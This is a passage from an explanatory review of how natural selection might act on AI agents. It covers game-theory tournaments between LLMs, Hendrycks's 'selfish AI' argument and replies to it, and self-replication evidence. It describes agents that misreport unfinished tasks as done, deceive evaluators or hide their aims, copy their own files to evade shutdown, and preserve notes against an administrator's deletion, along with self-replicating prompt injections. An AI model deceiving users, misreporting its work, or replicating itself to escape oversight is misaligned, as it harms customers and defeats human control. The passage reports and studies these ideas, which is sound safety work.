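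When the risk is only 0.1, failure does little damage. Qwen averages 19.8 in this example, while Gemini in the population of 30 averages just under 19.7. In the full calculation, selection likewise favoured Qwen at low risk in both populations. The actual games were less regular than the example. Groups with one Qwen and five Gemini agents reached the target in 11 of 30 games. The favoured model also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers left out one of the five models.

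A free rider in this game can harm its own group, which puts the free rider at a disadvantage against members of other groups. The deceiver in the harvesting game avoided this problem because the others kept cleaning.

### What recurs and what varies

The most consistent finding is that retaliating cooperators do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when errors are rare. They held off aggressive strategies written by all eight models in the tournaments. Cooperative agents could also stay dominant in a population in the contest between programs that read each other, but so could deceptive agents. In larger groups, where nobody can withhold help from just one member, selection tends to favour those who contribute least, except when a group's failure harms its free riders more than they gained by not contributing and they compete with members of other groups.

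The ranking of companies' models is much less consistent. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst in the donor game, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four Western models in the later tournaments. Zúñiga Bolívar found that the provider was the best predictor of the outcome, but that Google's two models differed substantially. Anthropic's were more alike, with aggressive takeover rates of 4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

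Studies that only measure behaviour find similar differences between models. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) split six copies of a small open model into two teams of three for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated more, even with unfamiliar opponents, when repeated play was combined with team rivalry than with either alone. Cogito did not, possibly because it understood the game less well. The agents did not reproduce, so the experiment shows how they respond to their surroundings but not which of them would spread.

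In most of the social games, the agents were cooperative, aggressive or deceptive because an experimenter had told them to be, so selection could only make these dispositions more or less common. A disposition that nobody requested can arise when prompts or advice change from one generation to the next. The clearest case so far is the tendency to answer quickly and wrongly in the token market.

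## Whether the results carry over to AI systems in use

Every population described so far existed because somebody set up a contest or filled a computer's memory with programs. Companies run AI agents for other reasons, and researchers disagree about whether selection acts on those agents in a similar way. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that it does and that it will tend to make the most influential AI systems selfish.

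### Hendrycks's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems vary, because companies, armies and private users want them for different purposes and adapt them accordingly.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adjust or imitate what already exists.
3. Some systems spread more than others, because people adopt the ones that work best for them.
4. Competition makes this selection strong. A company or country that holds its AI back for safety's sake loses ground to a rival that doesn't.
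5. Selection tends to favour selfish traits, so the most widespread systems will probably have them.

The first three premises are the conditions for natural selection given in the first section, and AI systems plainly meet them. The disagreement is about the effects of competition and whether selfishness follows.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system's own information spread, often to the detriment of others, whether or not the system intends it. A liver fluke is selfish in this sense when it drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and the fluke inside it. So is an AI agent that becomes awkward to switch off because a business depends on it. Hendrycks expects such traits to spread because they widen an agent's options. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can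 also break the law for profit when it won't be caught.

Hendrycks accepts that some of the mechanisms described earlier may favour cooperation among AI systems, but expects them to leave humans out. Helping a human spreads no copies of the agent's code, so kin selection does not favour it. Reciprocity lasts only while humans have something to offer. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit by helping a human and gains b units when the human helps in return. If the human plays tit-for-tat, cooperating benefits the agent only when the chance of another round is at least 1/b. This threshold rises from 33 to 91 per cent as b falls from 3 to 1.1. If b is below 1, the agent does better by exploiting the human, however long the relationship might last.

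At present b is large, since humans supply the computers and decide what runs on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a model in which selection can favour a mixture of behaviour that benefits humans and behaviour that doesn't, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. As an invented example, suppose self-directed agents triple in a good period and shrink to a fifth in a bad one, while agents that benefit humans hold steady in both. Over one good and one bad period, a self-directed lineage shrinks to 60 per cent of its original size. A lineage that divides evenly between the two behaviours in each period doubles and then shrinks to 60 per cent of that, ending 20 per cent larger than it began. The model doesn't assume that the agents care about humans, and under some conditions selection favours no helpful behaviour.

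### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders kept dogs that bit people from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and AI models meet that definition too. For example, developers decided what to build, release and withdraw in moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

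The donation game gives an idea of how many defectors a breeder has to remove. With the baseline of 1 from the first section, a rare defector among cooperators has a fitness of 4, while the cooperators have 3. Defectors can't invade if the breeder removes more than a quarter of them before they reproduce. When half the population defects, the breeder has to remove more than 40 per cent of defectors in each generation to reduce their share. When nine in ten defect, the breeder has to remove more than 77 per cent, so breeding works best if it starts early.

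Whether the results carry over also depends on how reliably the breeder detects defectors. If the breeder catches a certain kind of defector only one time in ten, that kind has an effective fitness of 3.6 and still invades the population.

A domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and that an army could select AI systems to be lethal. Selecting for milder traits can also cause harm. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering, and that the danger is that agents will confirm the beliefs of people already out of touch with reality.

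### More and less Darwinian processes

Behind the dispute is a question about what "natural selection" covers. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Boudry and Friederich use this idea to compare AI development with evolution in the wild:

| | Typical evolution in nature | AI models built by companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Where variation comes from** | Small, undirected mutations | Deliberate changes, some of them very large |
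| **Who passes traits on** | One or two parents | Many earlier models, including competitors' |
| **How copying works** | Accurate, with occasional errors | Near-perfect, with changes mostly added on purpose |
| **What does the selecting** | Whatever happens to kill or spare | People who can foresee some of the results |

Success also varies in how much it depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck or circumstances. Selection works most smoothly when small changes in design make small differences to success, so that a population can improve step by step.

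Boudry and Friederich think the dimension in the last row of the table matters most. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of selection. The minimal definition, which includes breeding, is enough to show that selection acts on AI, but the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks had considered this distinction and set it aside as unimportant to the theory. He is right that it doesn't affect whether a population will evolve, but it matters for predicting which traits the population will end up with.

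A competitive market has no single breeder, so it can produce results that nobody in it wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became safer in a competitive market because passengers wanted safety, regulators insisted on it, and an airline that neglected it could go out of business. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than an aircraft, which makes its dangers harder to list in advance, and that its developers don't understand its inner workings the way engineers understand a jet engine. But they add that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about genes, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

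### Customers choosing between two agents

The airline comparison works because a crash is hard to miss, but many failures of an AI agent are easier to overlook. For example, an honest agent given 100 tasks might complete 80 and report 20 failures. A bluffing agent might complete 75, report ten failures and pass off the other 15 as finished. Customers then choose which agent to keep using, and their choice can depend on whether they notice those 15 failures.

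If customers go by the reports, the bluffer scores 90 to the honest agent's 80 and gains customers. Hendrycks predicts this outcome, and it requires no bad intentions. If customers catch a share c of the false reports, the bluffer's apparent score drops to 90 − 15c, and the honest agent gains customers once c is above two thirds. If each false report they catch also makes them discount one piece of the bluffer's good work, the score is 90 − 30c, and they need to catch only more than a third. The airline argument therefore also holds here if customers check much of the work or punish dishonesty when they find it.

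Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, proved a more general version of the first result, using a model in which AI systems design their own successors and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If deceiving the human evaluators adds to a system's success on top of its real ability, selection favours both deception and ability. In the example, an agent that completed 85 tasks and hid ten of its 15 failures would appear to score 95 and beat the other two. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective results instead of human judgement. An automatic check of finished tasks would provide such results in the example, but plenty of work, such as giving advice, can't be checked this way.

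Whether the bluffer counts as selfish depends on the definition. By Hendrycks's definition it does, because bluffing helps it spread at its customers' expense. Boudry and Friederich call an agent selfish in the full sense only if it understands its own situation and has its continued existence as an unconditional goal. A bluffing agent may have no such goal. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the word means, and customers are left with 15 unfinished tasks under either definition.

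A more capable agent might work out what its developers select for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent with selfish aims to hide is already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also doubt that selfishness could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. But selection can produce a gap between tested and untested behaviour even in agents with no motive to deceive, as it did in some of Cicala and colleagues' machine-code programs.

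### Agents that copy their own files

Boudry and Friederich agree that Hendrycks's fears would be justified if AI systems escaped human control and reproduced by themselves, as domestic animals do when they go feral. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind.

An agent can reproduce without copying the large model it runs on. OpenClaw, which the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, is free software that lets a language model manage a user's files, email and calendar, according to Australia's ADM+S research centre. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a handful of text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes one called SOUL.md, which sets out the agent's personality and values. The agent reads it at the start of every session. The agents also write down what they learn, so their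 files change as they work.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, puts the size of these files at about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much. If an agent copies its files to another server and starts the software there, two agents with the same personality are running, and both can send requests to the same company's model. The essay's harmless example is a user who asks an agent to make one copy of itself while she sleeps, and the worrying version is a copy that nobody supervises.

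Such agents would vary because each one edits its own files. Their descendants would inherit the edits, and the agents that stayed running and made more copies would become more common without any developer choosing among them. Suppose an agent makes a copy every ten days on average and has a 12 per cent chance each day of being shut down. It leaves about 0.8 copies on average, so its line dies out. A less noticeable variant makes a copy only every 20 days but has a 4 per cent chance each day of being shut down. It leaves 1.25 copies on average, so its line grows. Selection would favour going unnoticed even though nobody had rewarded it, much as selection favoured parasites in Tierra.

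The variant could also have a lower risk because people find it useful and keep paying for it, so self-copying doesn't guarantee hostility. These agents would also need servers, money and access to a model, and the companies that supply these could cut the agents off. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and describes it as much smaller than the harm from models that copy their own weights. According to the paper, the agents would become harder to stop once selection had acted on them for a while.

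### What has happened so far

The essay describes a possibility, while the documented evidence concerns AI systems' ability to copy themselves, and most of it comes from tests. In April 2025 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results for seven leading models on the separate skills that replication requires. The models did well at tasks such as navigating a cloud provider's website but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access, and none could yet do everything required.

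A year later, models that researchers had told to copy themselves succeeded on machines with deliberate security flaws (Euronews, *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines*, 2026). In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests at Anthropic. Smaller models, which would fit on cheap household devices, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman thought small models might catch up within months, but cautioned that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

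Pieces of text have come closer to spreading by themselves. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI found instructions that led agents in simulated workplaces to copy the instructions into their own emails and files. 凤凰网's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, reports that agents on a public wiki posted notes to one another and made backup pages when an administrator began deleting them. The wiki case happened outside any test, but the agents preserved their notes rather than themselves.

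None of these reports describes selection among agents in the wild, which would require several generations of copies with inherited differences that affected which ones lasted. The closest example is still the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, where a harmful trait spread although nobody had rewarded it, but the researchers did the copying. OpenAI's response to the self-copying instructions looks like domestication, since Cross reports that the company plans to train future models against self-reproduction.

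### Where simulated populations differ from real ones

Even if selection does act on AI systems in use, the models in earlier sections rest on assumptions that may not hold there.

Most of the evolutionary models pair agents at random for each game. A business that assigns a team of agents to a project may well use the same AI model for all of them, so its agents would mostly meet their own kind. Some teams would easily exceed the assortment of one third that cooperation needs in the donation game, but the agents would be cooperating with copies of themselves. If they can tell teammates from outsiders, selection may favour helping the team and exploiting everyone else, as it did with handshakes.

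A simulated program can spread only if someone included it or a mutation produced it. Engineers don't have to wait for mutations, and they can borrow a competitor's idea as soon as they understand it. In Harris's model, where AI systems design new ones without limit, average fitness doesn't have to rise. A system that does well but designs poor successors eventually loses to one that does slightly worse but designs good ones. But fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of successors like itself. The model leaves out interactions between AI systems, so it can't predict whether they would cooperate.

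The models assume that only payoff determines which agents are copied, but customers also choose an agent for its price, or because it came with software they already had. These influences weaken selection on behaviour. In the first section's example, one generation cut the cooperators' share from 50 to 37.5 per cent. If the payoff counts for only a tenth of fitness (w = 0.1), their share falls only to 47.5 per cent. Laws and safety tests can even reverse selection by removing agents that would otherwise have spread.

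A simulation might contain thousands of programs that succeed or fail separately. In contrast, a few companies run most of the widely used AI models, each in a vast number of copies. An update changes all of a model's copies at about the same time, and retiring the model removes them all. Selection on the models themselves therefore acts on a population of only a handful, where chance matters much more. With five members and w = 0.1, a lone cooperator takes over from defectors about 14 per cent of the time, compared with four times in a million with 100 members. Generations are also slow, and a company that released two major models a year would need more than 12 years to complete the 25 rounds of Pilgrim and colleagues' market. Prompts and agents' personal files can change daily, so selection could act on those much sooner.

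Concentration also means that a new disposition needn't start out rare. One update from a company with 30 per cent of the market could lift tit-for-tat far above its threshold of 1 in 18, or introduce a disposition to exploit others just as quickly.
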